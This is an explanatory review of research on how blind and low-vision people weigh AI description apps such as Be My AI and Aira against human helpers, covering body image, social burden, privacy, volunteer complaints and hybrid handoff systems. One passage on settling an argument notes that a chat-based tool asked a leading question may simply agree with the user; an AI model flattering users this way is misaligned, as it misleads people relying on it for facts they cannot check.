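Demand for AI mirrors seems strong in at least some groups. The chief executive of Envision, which makes a similar app, told Costabel he was surprised by how many customers use it for makeup and outfits. He said their first question is often how they look. But most of the 21 people in *Before, I Asked My Mom* didn't use AI to check their appearance. Some relied on touch or called friends and family.

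#### Could it harm people's body image?

Helena Lewis-Smith, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, is concerned that AI lets blind people compare themselves with descriptions of other people's photos and with what the AI might describe as a perfect version of themselves. Psychologists worry that this could contribute to anxiety and depression.

The Tripartite Influence Model, a well-known theory described in *Enriching sociocultural perspectives on the effects of idealized body norms*, underlies this concern. It holds that people learn body ideals from peers, family and the media. They come to accept these ideals, compare themselves with them and become dissatisfied, which can lead to dieting and depression. Blind people already hear about the ideals from family and friends, but an AI mirror could make the comparison much easier because it is available all day and describes the user's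 own face.

That could plausibly cause harm, but no published study appears to have measured whether it does. Vision Australia (2026), a blindness organisation, described AI mirror apps in April as a way to check one's reflection independently and noted that research into their possible negative effects was under way.

Researchers already have suitable questionnaires. In *Self-image and beauty perception among unsighted youngsters aged 12-36 years*, Nóbrega Filho, Santos and colleagues (2024) asked 19 unsighted and 19 sighted young people about satisfaction with their bodies and pressure from family, peers and social media. A study of AI mirrors could ask blind people similar questions before they start using one and again six months later, and compare them with a group who keep asking friends. The comparison matters because relatives can also be cruel about appearance.

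Even if the study found some harm, that wouldn't mean blind people should avoid these apps. Mirrors make many sighted people unhappy, and most still want one. A smaller change would be for the tools to describe a face and rate it only if the user asks.

### Choosing a photo to post

A photo for social media has to suit an audience that the user knows and the AI usually doesn't. Participants in *Before, I Asked My Mom* found AI useful for quick facts about a picture, but some preferred a person's help with subjective or socially sensitive decisions about what to share.

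AI has still changed how some people share pictures. One of Xie's participants used to be shy about posting pictures because she didn't know what they looked like, and Be My AI's descriptions made her more confident. Three others used it to check the quality of their photos before posting them. One participant said that sighted people now feel they can send her pictures without the pressure of describing them perfectly.

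Some of this work takes little judgement. Someone with 30 holiday photos can use AI to discard the blurred ones and those with a head cut off, then ask a friend which of the last three to post. Similarly, one woman in the makeup study might check her mascara with Be My AI, call Aira if she needs to, and still ask someone in person afterwards. This takes a while, and another participant said she didn't have time to use technology well while putting on makeup.

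### Wanting the company

Some people want a human helper partly for the company. The best evidence comes from virtual reality (VR), where people wearing headsets move through a computer-generated place and can meet others. In *The Guide Has Your Back*, Collins, Jung and colleagues (2023) had 16 blind and low-vision people explore three virtual parks with a sighted guide. The guide, a researcher in another location, had her own figure in the park. Participants could hold on to her to move together, ask her what was around them, and send her to fetch things.

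All the participants had the same guide, who was told to be fairly passive, but they treated her very differently. Nine used her as a tool, and over 90% of what they asked her was purely practical. Five treated her as a companion. One of them chatted with her about Easter and television shows from his childhood, then encouraged her to join a group of dancing figures. Four people, including two of the nine, felt that having a guide made them less independent.

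Participants also disagreed about whether other people should notice the guide. Several liked the idea of a parrot on their shoulder that would discreetly give them information, and one wanted the guide to be invisible. Another saw a guide as someone who becomes part of the group and shouldn't be ignored.

Collins and colleagues then asked how people would feel about an AI guide. Participants liked that it would give them more independence. Two said they would feel less of a burden, since no sighted person would have to drag them around. Another liked that it would always be available, but worried that it would malfunction at a social event and he would end up in the fountain. Someone else wanted a human as a backup.

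None of them had tried an AI guide, so these are predictions. They had also just spent about half an hour in the parks with a helpful person, which may have made a human guide more attractive. Collins, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *An AI Guide to Enhance Accessibility of Social Virtual Reality*, have since built an AI guide, partly because there aren't enough human guides. It has six personas, each with its own behaviour and appearance. The team plans to use it to study which forms and functions people prefer, which should be more informative than asking people to imagine a guide.

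Some people already get a kind of company from AI. A participant in *Before, I Asked My Mom* uses Replika, a companion chatbot, to share personal thoughts without fear of judgement, because she can't always do that with her family. Better AI guides might win over more people like her and people who doubt that AI can describe a scene accurately, but they would probably do less to persuade the man who had talked to his guide about Easter. He said he preferred a human for the social interaction, whether or not the AI worked well.

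## Why people avoid human helpers

Even people who like talking to sighted helpers don't want to do it every time they need a label read. Wiberg, who founded Be My Eyes, said on *Made For Us* that he uses Be My AI when he doesn't feel like talking to a person, such as early on a Monday morning. Calling a volunteer is free and the volunteer is probably friendly, but he would still have to be sociable.

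Blind and low-vision people avoid human helpers partly because asking can embarrass them or make them feel like a burden or indebted to the helper. They also avoid asking because they don't want to wait, the request is private, or they would rather manage alone.

### Burdening family and bothering volunteers

In July 2023 Buckley, the chief executive of Be My Eyes, told a convention of the National Federation of the Blind why the company was adding AI to an app built around volunteers. Users had given two main reasons for hesitating to call, according to *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind* (Buckley, 2024), the printed version of the speech. Some didn't want to talk to a stranger, and one woman told Buckley she didn't always want to call because her kitchen might be messy. Others didn't want to bother a volunteer when someone else might need the help more.

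Buckley was promoting Be My AI, so he had a motive to stress the problems it would solve. But those problems were with his own company's main service, which makes his account more believable. He didn't give figures for how many users felt this way.

The fear of taking a volunteer away from someone else is mostly mistaken. Be My Eyes had 6.7 million volunteers at the time for a little over half a million users, and many volunteers wait a long time for a call. Buckley said volunteers describe the calls as the best moment of their day, and he urged the audience to call more. People who know that thousands of volunteers are free may still feel silly calling one to ask which sock is navy.

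The worry about being a burden is more realistic with relatives. A husband who gets ten questions a day is interrupted ten times, and he can't pass the questions to someone else. Lee and colleagues noted in 2018 that many people with visual impairments worry about burdening loved ones, and that strangers aren't always helpful. A paid interpreter avoids part of this, because the caller owes the interpreter nothing beyond the fee, but the interpreter still sees inside the caller's home.

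At the same convention, Buckley announced Be My Eyes Groups, which lets users choose 15 to 20 trusted friends and relatives to receive their calls first. He suggested it for messy kitchens and high-stakes questions. Users can avoid calling a stranger this way, but their requests go back to the people they were trying not to burden.

### Questions too small for a person

The best evidence that people use AI to avoid the social burden of asking other people for help comes from the earlier diary study, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, which tested an app that used Microsoft's captioning models. Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) had 16 blind and low-vision people use the app for two weeks, then interviewed them about how they chose between it and human help.

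Participants preferred the app for questions they didn't think were worth a person's time. One woman found a pair of glasses and didn't know if they were her husband's sunglasses or her own old reading glasses. She was happy to find out without having to call him. Another said she has a lot of family and friends but isn't going to "go out of [her] way and ask them" when technology can describe the thing for her.

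In other cases, there was no good way to ask. A man sharing a hotel room wanted to know whether his roommate was in the other bed. He didn't want to check by touch in case the roommate was asleep, so he photographed the bed. Talking to a volunteer could have woken the roommate. A woman who wanted a chapel to herself photographed it and concluded it was empty because the description didn't mention any people. This was risky, because 36% of that app's descriptions didn't match the photo at all.

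People used the app instead of asking someone, even though on average they rated their trust in its descriptions at only 2.43 out of 4 and their satisfaction at 2.76 out of 5. This suggests that, for small questions, people will put up with quite a lot of inaccuracy to avoid asking for help. The study probably exaggerates how often they do this, because participants had to submit at least one photo a day and may have taken some to answer questions they would otherwise have ignored. The researchers acknowledge this effect for the 12% of photos that people took just to test the app.

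One man tested an AI tool by photographing the same window from several distances to learn how far away to stand. Gonzalez and colleagues think blind people would consider it rude to test a human helper like this, so not having to worry about rudeness with AI also makes it easier to learn what the AI can do.

Reluctance to impose on others also helps explain why people ask AI things that they never asked a person. Suppose that asking a relative feels like the same imposition whatever the question. Someone might still ask whether the milk is off, but not what is on a friend's mug. They can ask an app about the mug too, so a count of AI requests overstates how much human help AI has replaced.

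### Settling an argument

One participant was on a taxiing plane with a friend who was also blind or had low vision, and they argued about whether they were near the runway or close to the airport. The participant took a picture through the window and used an AI app to settle the argument. The two men believed that AI would be unbiased, and using it meant they didn't have to involve another person.

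The app was "unbiased" in the sense that it had no stake in the dispute. The same would be true of a volunteer or the passenger in the next seat, so the app's advantage was mainly that the user didn't have to ask anyone. It is much harder to establish that the app was unbiased in the sense of not tending to err in one direction. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that apps should come with a disclaimer about accuracy so that users know how much to trust an "unbiased" opinion.

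One advantage of the older app for settling arguments was that neither friend could influence its answer, since it gave a single description and took no questions. A current chat-based tool lets the user ask "that's the runway, isn't it?", and the model may simply agree. People using one to settle an argument should probably agree on a neutral question first, or just ask for a description.

### Waiting for someone to be free

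Be My AI is available at any hour, but Be My Eyes doesn't call volunteers when it is night where they live, so the wait for a volunteer depends on the time and the caller's language. At 3am, an English speaker in London can reach volunteers in North America who are still awake, but a Danish speaker in Copenhagen can reach only Danish speakers who live far from Denmark.

In *AccessShare*, Kamikubo, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues (2024) asked ten blind people to photograph objects at home with smart glasses and then decide whether the researchers could publish the photos for AI training. To help them decide, the researchers built a web page where software flagged features such as a visible face. The flags were often vague. For example, "More than one object detected" didn't identify the other object. Even so, only one of the ten went through the photos with a sighted person before discussing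 them with the researchers.

When Kamikubo and colleagues proposed a feature for bringing in a sighted helper, half of the participants saw no need for it or had concerns. One pointed out that somebody would have to be available whenever a decision was due, "and not everyone's going to". Four had trouble finding sighted help they trusted. Their realistic alternative to AI was often no help, or help from someone they would rather not ask.

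### Which requests people still take to humans

People consider the stakes of a task as well as the social burden of asking for help. In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision users of generative AI in the US, who deliberately used AI for low-stakes tasks, such as drafting emails and making presentations. For financial or medical information, or anything critical to navigation, they preferred a human, even though it meant asking for help.

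Participants said that taking routine questions to AI made them more independent and reduced the social burden of asking. It also let them save requests to friends and family for things that needed a person. On this account, AI improves those relationships by handling the routine requests.

Dey and colleagues think people ask humans for help despite the drawbacks partly because of accountability. A relative who isn't sure about a label can say so and look again if asked. If the relative gets it wrong, the blind or low-vision person can work out with them what happened, which is usually harder with an AI tool.

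In practice, the line between low and high stakes is less clear. In Garg and colleagues' 2025 survey, 45% of respondents would mostly use AI for medication labels. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since they recruited different people and some survey respondents may have only wanted to know which bottle they were holding. But people may also break a rule they state in an interview ("never for medical things") when it's 11pm and nobody is around. Dey and colleagues' examples of low-stakes tasks, emails and presentations, aren't things people would normally call a volunteer about, so the sunglasses and the hotel bed are better evidence for small visual questions.

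Dey and colleagues also point out that the strategy relies on people knowing in advance which questions are high-stakes. This is often easy, as with a pill bottle, but it is harder with post. Someone sorting letters with an AI tool might treat the job as trivial, and if the tool mistakes a final demand for an advert, the error could cost them hundreds of pounds.

### Who gets to see a sensitive document

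Bank statements and medical letters are where social cost and privacy pull hardest. Earlier surveys asked whether people preferred humans or AI in general. The American Foundation for the Blind asked about sensitive documents in two versions, which makes the answers much more informative. In the first, the AI tool neither saved nor shared the images. In the second, it shared them with a technology company. Hanuschock and Silverman report how many people would prefer AI to a human reader:

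| What happens to the images | Disabled users | Nondisabled users |
|---|---|---|
| The tool neither saves nor shares them | 60% | 60% |
| The tool shares them with a technology company | 17% | 28% |

The two versions differ only in what happens to the images. The tool reads the document equally well in both, and the human option is the same, yet AI goes from being the majority's choice to a small minority's. At least 43% of disabled users must have changed their answer. These people chose between a human and AI based on who would end up with the information. They wanted to keep it from another person, but they wanted even more to keep it from a company.

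The "disabled users" in the table are 290 people who are blind or have low vision and 168 sighted people with other disabilities. Hanuschock and Silverman don't give separate figures for the blind and low-vision group, but the totals set limits on them if everyone answered. In the first version, 60% of the 458 disabled users is about 275 people. Even if that included all 168 sighted people, the other 107 would be 37% of the blind and low-vision group. In the second version, 17% is about 78 people, which is at most 27% of the blind and low-vision group. So support for AI fell among blind and low-vision users too, by at least ten percentage points and probably by far more.

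Disabled users were less willing than nondisabled users to let a company have the images. This contradicts the common assumption, which Hanuschock and Silverman set out to test, that disabled people will happily trade privacy for access. Disabled users may have thought more about sharing such images, since sighted people rarely need to show anyone a bank statement in order to read it.

The question has two limitations. The first version combined not saving with not sharing, so we can't tell from the answers how people feel about a tool that stores images but doesn't share them. The published results also describe the alternative only as "a human reader", so someone imagining their wife and someone imagining a stranger on a video call could reasonably give opposite answers.

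#### What people say and what their apps do

Many people already use tools like the second version. When someone takes a photo with Be My AI, the app uploads it to OpenAI, as Wiberg explained on *Made For Us*. Users can't check whether OpenAI keeps the photo or for how long, which depends on agreements that few of them will have read.

One person in the Mississippi centre's 2023 survey liked Be My AI's descriptions but wouldn't use it for work because of concerns about data collection, according to an article published by the American Foundation for the Blind. Information at work often belongs to a client or an employer, so the user may not have the right to share it.

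Others get used to the privacy risk. One of Dey and colleagues' participants was at first wary of photographing things like a card, but now uses the tools more and says "convenience kind of wins". Another trusted some AI companies less than Be My Eyes or Microsoft, but was less bothered by this because those companies' products were so useful. Answers to a hypothetical question about sensitive documents are therefore probably a better guide to what people would like than to what they do when they need a letter read and nobody is home to help.

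#### A helper that doesn't judge, run by a company that keeps records

In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) offer a good explanation of why the same person can find AI both more and less private than a human. They interviewed 12 disabled adults, five of them blind or with low vision, about telling AI assistants about their disabilities. Six found it easier to tell an assistant than a person. Three told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted.

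The six participants who found it easier to tell an AI about their disability were thinking of the assistant. It needs the information and doesn't judge, and telling it has no social consequences. One participant with low vision or blindness would rather tell an AI than a taxi driver, because drivers had accepted a ride and then cancelled on learning that the passenger was blind. The three who held back were thinking of the company that stores the conversation. Of the five blind and low-vision participants, three were thinking of the assistant and two of the company.

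This matches the foundation's results closely. When people are told that a tool won't save or share anything, they no longer have to consider the company behind it, and most prefer the machine, which doesn't judge them. Mentioning a technology company makes them consider it again. The study can't show that this is what happened in the survey, because it included only 12 interviews and its topic isn't quite the same as showing someone a bank statement. But this explanation is more convincing than supposing that people are confused about whether they care about privacy.

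It also suggests that people would be more willing to let a company reuse what they had said if it wasn't tied to their identity and served a common purpose, such as research. Five of the 12 found reuse more acceptable under those conditions. One of the most cautious participants, who is blind, even saw a benefit, because data from disabled people could counteract the stereotypes in AI models.

#### Showing more than they meant to

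Blind people have a harder time protecting their privacy in photos because they can't see what else is in the shot. Participants in Kamikubo and colleagues' study took care not to photograph personal information or other people, but the researchers still found identifying details in the photos, including faces. Some of the faces were the researchers' own, visible on laptop screens because the study ran over video calls. In everyday use, a letter behind a tin of soup would get into a photo the same way.

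A sighted volunteer would see the letter too, and might mention it, which would give the user a chance to move it, but by then the volunteer would already have noticed it. One of Kamikubo's participants worried that a helper who discovered sensitive information might take advantage of it, because "people are nosy". Another disliked the idea of "random people" looking at the photos, and said that people are less predictable than computers, which only do what they are programmed to do.

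### Complaints about calls to volunteers

Brigham and Kohno (September 2026) analysed 1,428 critical reviews of Be My Eyes, which connects callers with volunteers they don't know. Some reviewers described harassment, mainly of volunteers rather than callers, and some described volunteers giving false information. Reviewers also raised concerns about the rules against showing private papers on a call and the sharing of call videos for AI training.

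These problems affect the choice between humans and AI differently. Harassment of volunteers is serious for the service but gives blind people little reason to avoid calling. False information does give them a reason, although AI tools have the same fault. Because of the rules on private papers, people take some of the most sensitive requests to a relative, a paid interpreter or AI instead.

Of these complaints, the one about AI training most weakens the case for human help as the private option. A person might call a volunteer to keep a document away from technology companies, but if a company then uses video of the call to train an AI model, the document has reached both a stranger and a company.

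None of this gives the rate at which calls go wrong, which would be

rate = calls with the problem ÷ all calls.

Reviews don show how common a problem is, because they don't give the total number of calls and they include only problems that someone noticed and chose to write about. Suppose harassment and false information each affect 1,000 calls. If one in ten people who are harassed writes a review, and one in a hundred who get false information does, there will be 100 reviews about harassment and ten about false information. A reader would conclude that harassment was ten times as common. People who get false information probably would write fewer reviews, since someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

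The number of calls a reviewer has had also affects the review. A volunteer who waits months for a first call and gets an abusive one has no good calls to weigh against it, while a blind user with one bad call in fifty may well leave five stars. The reviews are evidence that such calls happen and can help Be My Eyes decide what to fix, but they can't show that volunteers are harassed more often than users are.

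#### Volunteers who film their calls

Some volunteers post videos of their calls on social media. Be My Eyes' *Respect, Trust, and Scale* (2026) puts the rate at fewer than 0.002% of calls, or 30 in 1.5 million. The total number of calls is known, but the count of videos has the same weakness as the reviews, because it can include only the posts that the company knows about. Almost all of the videos come from a second device, such as a friend's phone, so the app can't detect the recording, and a blind caller can't see that someone is filming.

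If the figure is accurate, a person who makes 50 calls a year for ten years has about a 1% chance of ending up in a posted video. If the company finds out about only one post in ten, the chance is nearly 10%. The one-in-ten rate is made up for illustration, and nobody knows the real one. Many people would accept a 1% risk of a stranger posting a clip of their soup tin, but fewer would accept a 10% risk of a stranger posting a clip of their bedroom.

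The company says it bans volunteers when it can identify them and asks social media sites to take the videos down, but that the sites are slow and sometimes don't reply. It also suggests using Groups for private calls.

The post calls the "look how cool it was to help a blind person" genre of videos dehumanizing, and a blind employee compared it to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who discovers that his whole life has been on television. Buckley's reassurance that volunteers love the calls will please some callers, but others just want to know if the milk is off and don't want their call to be the highlight of a volunteer's day.

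### Does human help weaken independence?

Some blind people object to remote helpers even when the helper is polite, discreet and right. One of Kamikubo and colleagues' participants said the services "have set us back into independence not forward". The participant had watched people call for help with things they could have worked out themselves, and thought this had done blind people a great deal of harm, despite the best intentions.

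This is partly a claim about skills. Someone who calls a volunteer whenever two tins feel alike may never learn to label them, and will be stuck when the phone runs out of battery. The claim is plausible, as some sighted people can no longer find their way without satellite navigation. But the participant was describing what they had seen, and Kamikubo and colleagues didn't test whether people who use these services become less capable. The people who call most may have had the fewest skills to begin with.

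If the worry is about skills, it applies just as much to AI, and perhaps more, since AI is quicker and involves no social discomfort to discourage overuse. Yet the same participant wanted better automatic descriptions so that nobody would need sighted help. That makes sense if independence means not having to rely on another person. With a description from software, the user decides when to ask and what to do next without a sighted person's involvement.

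Independence can mean not relying on other people or not relying on a company, and people who mean one often seem to get an answer about the other. A cane, braille labels and a good memory provide both kinds. Be My AI lets people avoid relying on others, but only by relying on a company.

Another objection is that independence should not be the only goal. *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (Bennett, Brady and Branham, 2018) draws on disability studies and the work of disability activists to argue for interdependence as a complement to independence. On this view, everybody relies on other people, and giving and receiving help is an ordinary part of life. Sighted people also get lifts, ask colleagues to proofread things and rely on others to fix their boilers.

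They also argue that disabled people do some of the work of getting access, and that this work is important but often understated. For example, crediting only the sighted volunteer with finding the stain on Laura's blanket would overlook that Laura cleared the bed, moved the camera and used her hand as a landmark.

Only one of Kamikubo's participants reviewed the photos with a sighted relative, and their review is an example of interdependence. The pair looked for "things that we didn't want" in the pictures and then made the decision together. The relative was helping the participant check the photos, but also had an interest in whether they became public, since the relative might appear in the background. It would have been odd for the participant to decide alone in the name of independence.

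Help can turn into control, for instance when a relative who reads the post starts deciding which letters matter. Help is also easier to see as ordinary when it goes both ways. A couple can trade reading for cooking over many years, but a person who calls a volunteer can't return the favour and may still feel indebted, even if they accept that interdependence is normal. So someone who is happy to depend on their sister may still prefer to ask AI about something as small as a pair of sunglasses.

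Having people to ask also makes it easier to turn AI down. The cautious blind participant in Taheri and colleagues' study has a sighted spouse, a paid visual interpreter service and decades of practice at doing things without AI, and knows that many blind people lack these. A person with none of them may have to send a bank statement to a technology company or leave it unread.

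## Systems that combine AI and human helpers

A person who doubts what an AI tool told them about a bank statement can ask a relative, but they have to explain the problem again and find the right page and line. Several companies now offer AI and human help in one service, which can save some of this work. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person checks, corrects or completes what the AI does. In a handoff, an AI tool passes a request to a human helper, or the helper passes it back.

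There are four main ways to organise such help:

| Arrangement | What goes in | Who brings in a person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers answer photo questions | One photo and one spoken question | Nobody needs to, because people answer everything | A bad photo means starting again |
| AI first, with a person on request | Photos and a chat | The user | The user may not notice a mistake |
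| AI that hands off by itself | Photos and a chat, or live video | The software | The software may not detect its own mistake |
| Human agent supported by computer vision | Live video, location and maps | Nobody needs to, because an agent takes every call | Every call takes up an agent's time |

### VizWiz and its one-photo limit

VizWiz, which Bigham and colleagues introduced in 2010, let a blind person take a photo, record a question about it and send both to sighted crowd workers, who replied in text. People used it to read text, identify colours, find objects and get fashion advice, according to Xie and colleagues. No AI answered the questions, so users often had to wait for a worker to respond.

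The bigger problem was that each question came with a single photo. If the label was facing away from the camera, the worker could only report this, and the user had to send a new photo and wait again. When a share s of photos shows the answer and each reply takes w minutes, the average wait for a usable answer is

w / s.

If half the photos are good enough and each reply takes two minutes (both invented figures), a user waits four minutes on average for a usable answer. On a video call, the user can turn a bottle to show the label in seconds.

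*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared a sample of 495 VizWiz questions with 363 conversations between 11 blind people and Be My AI, which accepts further photos. About 7% of the VizWiz questions were unanswerable, compared with 5.5% of the Be My AI conversations. In another 10.4% of the Be My AI conversations, the question became answerable only after the user sent more photos, which suggests that these conversations would have failed under a one-photo limit.

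Researchers later released more than 31,000 VizWiz questions, each with ten crowdsourced answers. AI developers could then train and test models on photos that blind people had taken.

### A human check on request

When a user selects Aira Verify in Aira's Access AI, the app sends the photos, the user's messages and the AI's replies to a human interpreter, according to Aira's *In Case You Missed It*. A user in AppleVis' *Access AI from AIRA Explorer* reported getting back an "OK" or a revised description in around 30 seconds. Checks are free, but a call started from the chat normally uses the customer's minutes. Users can also reopen an old chat to have it checked.

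A 30-second check is worthwhile for much smaller worries than a five-minute call. But the user still has to suspect a mistake or be careful enough to check anyway. The interpreter also sees only the photos, so if glare covers the dose, they can't ask the user to tilt the bottle without a call.

Aira's interpreters see the AI's answer before they give their own, which could make them more likely to accept it. Aira could measure this by planting wrong AI answers among the requests and counting how many the interpreters correct.

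Be My Eyes sells a version of this arrangement for offices, called Workplace. The software describes what is on an employee's screen and can also call a group of sighted colleagues whom the employer has chosen in advance. The first available colleague sees the screen and hears the employee. Be My Eyes recommends a human for problems such as a mysterious software error or a complicated procedure. Prices start at $60 a month per user. Unlike the volunteer service, Workplace depends on an employer who will pay and colleagues who have time.

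### Can users fix the answer themselves?

Sometimes an AI answer is accurate but too long, vague or about the wrong thing. Users don't need to call a person if they can get a better answer by asking the AI differently. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied how well asking differently works.

Their 11 participants practised with Be My AI in a lab, used it for ten days in daily life and then discussed the results. In the lab, they learned five techniques:

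- telling the AI whether a reply was helpful
- asking for more or less detail
- stating a goal, such as following a low-carb diet
- explaining the reason for a request
- describing what a missing object looks like

Mostly, though, participants just asked direct questions, which appeared in an average of 75% of each person's conversations during the ten days. One woman compared asking questions to googling and said the techniques wouldn't come naturally to her.

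Stating a goal became more popular with practice. Two participants were reluctant to try it in the lab but later named it a favourite. One of them found that Be My AI applied his goal to later photos in the same conversation, so he didn't have to repeat it.

By contrast, ten of the 11 participants expected to describe objects for the AI to look for, but this technique appeared in only 6.6% of the daily-life conversations. It requires a blind person to know what the object looks like, and one participant wasn't sure what her own keychain looked like.

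Participants also invented techniques. One told the AI that her next photo would show her hand touching a bottle, and asked which way to move it. Another explained that she was blind and couldn't see how she had framed the photo. Be My AI then described where things were in relation to nearby objects, which is more useful than a description like "top left of the image". Telling the AI about one's blindness isn't a dependable technique, though, since Chang and colleagues' participants had found that it made little difference with ChatGPT.

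Some of the obstacles came from Be My AI itself. It didn't accept a question with the first photo, so users had to get a general description before they could ask what they wanted to know. Six participants considered this a critical limitation. In the daily-life conversations, the median user input was 10 words and the median output was 160. The tool also didn't save people's preferences between conversations. One of the 11 participants wanted a "hurry button" that would shorten the answer to "no stain, it's good to go". Aira's Access AI already has three settings for the amount of detail.

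The study shows that users often know what they want before they take the photo, so letting them ask then is an easy improvement that involves no human helper. It doesn't show that the techniques made answers more accurate, because participants chose when to use them and used them most in the longest, most troublesome conversations.

### How much time did AI save at Microsoft?

In November 2023, Microsoft started offering Be My AI to blind and low-vision people who contacted its Disability Answer Desk, a technical support service. They could ask the AI about anything from an Excel formula to reinstalling Windows, and switch to a human agent if it didn't help.

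Be My Eyes announced that only 10% of people who tried the AI went on to an agent. AI sessions averaged 4 minutes, compared with 12 minutes for calls that an agent answered. To see what these figures could mean for the whole service, suppose that everyone starts with the AI. Let a be the minutes spent with it, r the share of people who go on to an agent, and h the minutes the agent then needs. On average,

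total time = a + r × h

agent's time = r × h.

If an agent needs the usual 12 minutes for these cases, the mean total is 4 + 0.10 × 12 = 5.2 minutes, including 1.2 minutes of an agent's time.

The cases that reach an agent are probably harder than average, since the AI has dealt with the easy ones. If they take 24 minutes, the total is 6.4 minutes:

| | Mean total time | Mean agent time |
|---|---|---|
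| Everyone goes straight to an agent | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| AI first, then 12 minutes with an agent | 5.2 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| AI first, then 24 minutes with an agent | 6.4 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

Even with the less favourable assumption, agents spend 80% less time per caller. Callers would save time on average if fewer than a third of them needed an agent, or fewer than two-thirds if those cases took only 12 minutes.

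The AI delays the people it can't help, which the average doesn't show. Someone who spends four minutes with it and then 24 with an agent takes 28 minutes to solve a problem that an agent alone would have solved in 24. The loss is small and affects one caller in ten, but it could fall on the same people repeatedly if their problems are usually hard.

These calculations also assume that the AI would do as well with all callers as it did with those who chose to use it, but callers with simple problems may have been more willing to try it. Be My Eyes was selling the product to other companies when it published the figures, and it has not said how many sessions they cover.

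### Why a low handoff rate doesn't prove the answers were right

Be My Eyes described the same result as a 90% "successful resolution rate". The company counted a session as a success if the caller didn't go on to an agent. But people also end a session without going on to an agent because they have given up, have decided to ask someone else, or believe a wrong answer.

Suppose 1,000 people start with the AI and 100 go on to an agent. Of the other 900, 90 give up and 90 leave believing a wrong answer. The AI has helped 720 people, or 72%, but the company would report 90%.

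The proportions are invented, but both things happen. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study, 53 of the 363 daily-life conversations were fairly short and unsuccessful, and the users often stopped early. One woman wanted the directions for a razor, took three photos that all missed the relevant part of the box, and quit. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs. The man whose AI tool missed the mould on his cheese would have had no reason to ask a human helper if his friend hadn't been there.

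Undetected mistakes are probably rarer in technical support than in reading labels. If the AI gives the wrong instructions for restarting a laptop, the caller will notice that it hasn't restarted. But callers could also ask Be My AI to describe a PowerPoint presentation, and a blind person can't easily tell if the AI has misread a chart.

The satisfaction score, 4.85 out of 5, has the same weakness, because callers can only lower their ratings for mistakes they notice. Microsoft could get better evidence by having experts check a random sample of sessions against the original screens and asking callers a week later whether the problem was solved. Without checks like these, a company can raise its reported success rate by hiding the button for a human agent.

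### When should an AI hand off by itself?

Automatic handoff from AI to a human helper is appealing because the user may not know that the AI's answer is wrong. The software needs a rule, called a trigger, for when to pass a request to a person.

Handing a question to a human only when the AI abstains could work very badly, because the AI may give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the VisionPal app abstained on 59 questions and gave false information in answer to 122. If it had handed off every abstention, users would still have received all 122 wrong answers.

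A system that called a person after each VisionPal refusal would also have handed off the wrong tasks. VisionPal tended to refuse to read sensitive text but guess at unreadable text, so the system could have shown a stranger a legible private letter and left a blurred pill bottle label to the AI.

A long conversation might seem a better sign of trouble. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues sorted the 363 conversations by length and outcome, counting each exchange as a round:

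| Type of conversation | Number | Median rounds | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and successful | 286 | 2 | 1–7 |
| Short or medium, and unsuccessful | 53 | 3 | 1–9 |
| Long, with mixed results | 24 | 10.5 | 8–21 |

Offering a human helper after eight rounds with the AI would catch all 24 long conversations, including one in which a woman took ten rounds to find the ranch dressing in her fridge. But it would miss most of the unsuccessful conversations, because at least half of them were over by the third round. Offering a helper after three rounds would catch more failures but also interrupt people who were about to get their answer.

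The software could instead estimate the chance that its answer is right, and hand off when

estimated chance of being right < threshold.

This works only if the estimates are lower for wrong answers. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. One trigger passes 60 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones to a person, so 40 wrong answers reach users. Another passes on 10 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so 90 wrong answers reach users. Both triggers hand off 105 requests, so a company that published only its handoff rate would report 10.5% with either one.

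Dividing tasks between AI and humans by type avoids having to detect errors. In Double Tap's *AI with a Human Touch*, Aira described using AI for "micro moments" such as reading post, checking the colour of clothes or scanning a hotel thermostat, while interpreters handle complex navigation and live guidance. This is simple, but tasks of the same type can vary a lot in importance, as reading post can mean reading a pizza menu or a final demand. Thermostats aren't always easy for AI either, since one of Xie and colleagues' participants had to call a volunteer about hers.

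#### An interpreter who listens in

In the trial that Aira and Google announced in 2025, a human interpreter silently monitored every AI session. Either the interpreter or the user could switch to human help if the AI hallucinated or had other problems, according to Danielsen (2025), in *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project*. The companies excluded outdoor navigation, partly for safety.

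A sighted interpreter watching the same video can notice mistakes that neither the AI nor the user would catch. But this saves no interpreter time, because a four-minute session takes the interpreter four minutes, compared with an average of 1.2 minutes in the Microsoft example with 12-minute handoffs. One interpreter could watch several sessions at once, but would then miss more mistakes.

Constant supervision makes more sense as a way to learn when handoffs are needed. Each time an interpreter steps in, the developers get an example of a problem the software failed to handle. They could use these examples to build a trigger for handoffs, then test it on other sessions. Neither Danielsen nor Double Tap reports how often interpreters stepped in.

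In all of these services, a human still decides whether to bring in another person. Be My AI referred some of the 11 users to professionals when they wanted advice on medication, but a user who is referred still has to find the professional.

### Helping the human agent to see

AI can also assist the human helper instead of answering the user. *Human-AI Collaboration for Remote Sighted Assistance* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines where this might help, using earlier research on the difficulties helpers face and interviews with 12 people with visual impairments who used remote help. The interviews first appeared in a 2022 conference paper, before Be My AI existed.

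Agents often struggle to work out where the caller is. GPS can be wrong by about five metres, and by more near tall buildings, so an agent may not know whether the caller is on the pavement or in the road. The camera also has a narrower field of view than human vision (about 50 degrees in one earlier study, compared with up to 180), so the agent can't see a cyclist approaching from the side. Some agents get motion sickness when the phone hangs around the caller's neck.

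All the interviewees found indoor navigation harder than outdoor navigation, mostly because agents lacked good floor plans. One woman spent about 20 minutes with an agent getting from one shop to another in a big mall. Agents commonly dealt with this by looking for an employee in uniform and having the caller ask them for help.

Yu and colleagues identified ten problems that neither agents nor computer vision, which is software that extracts information from images, can fully solve alone. They proposed a division of labour for each:

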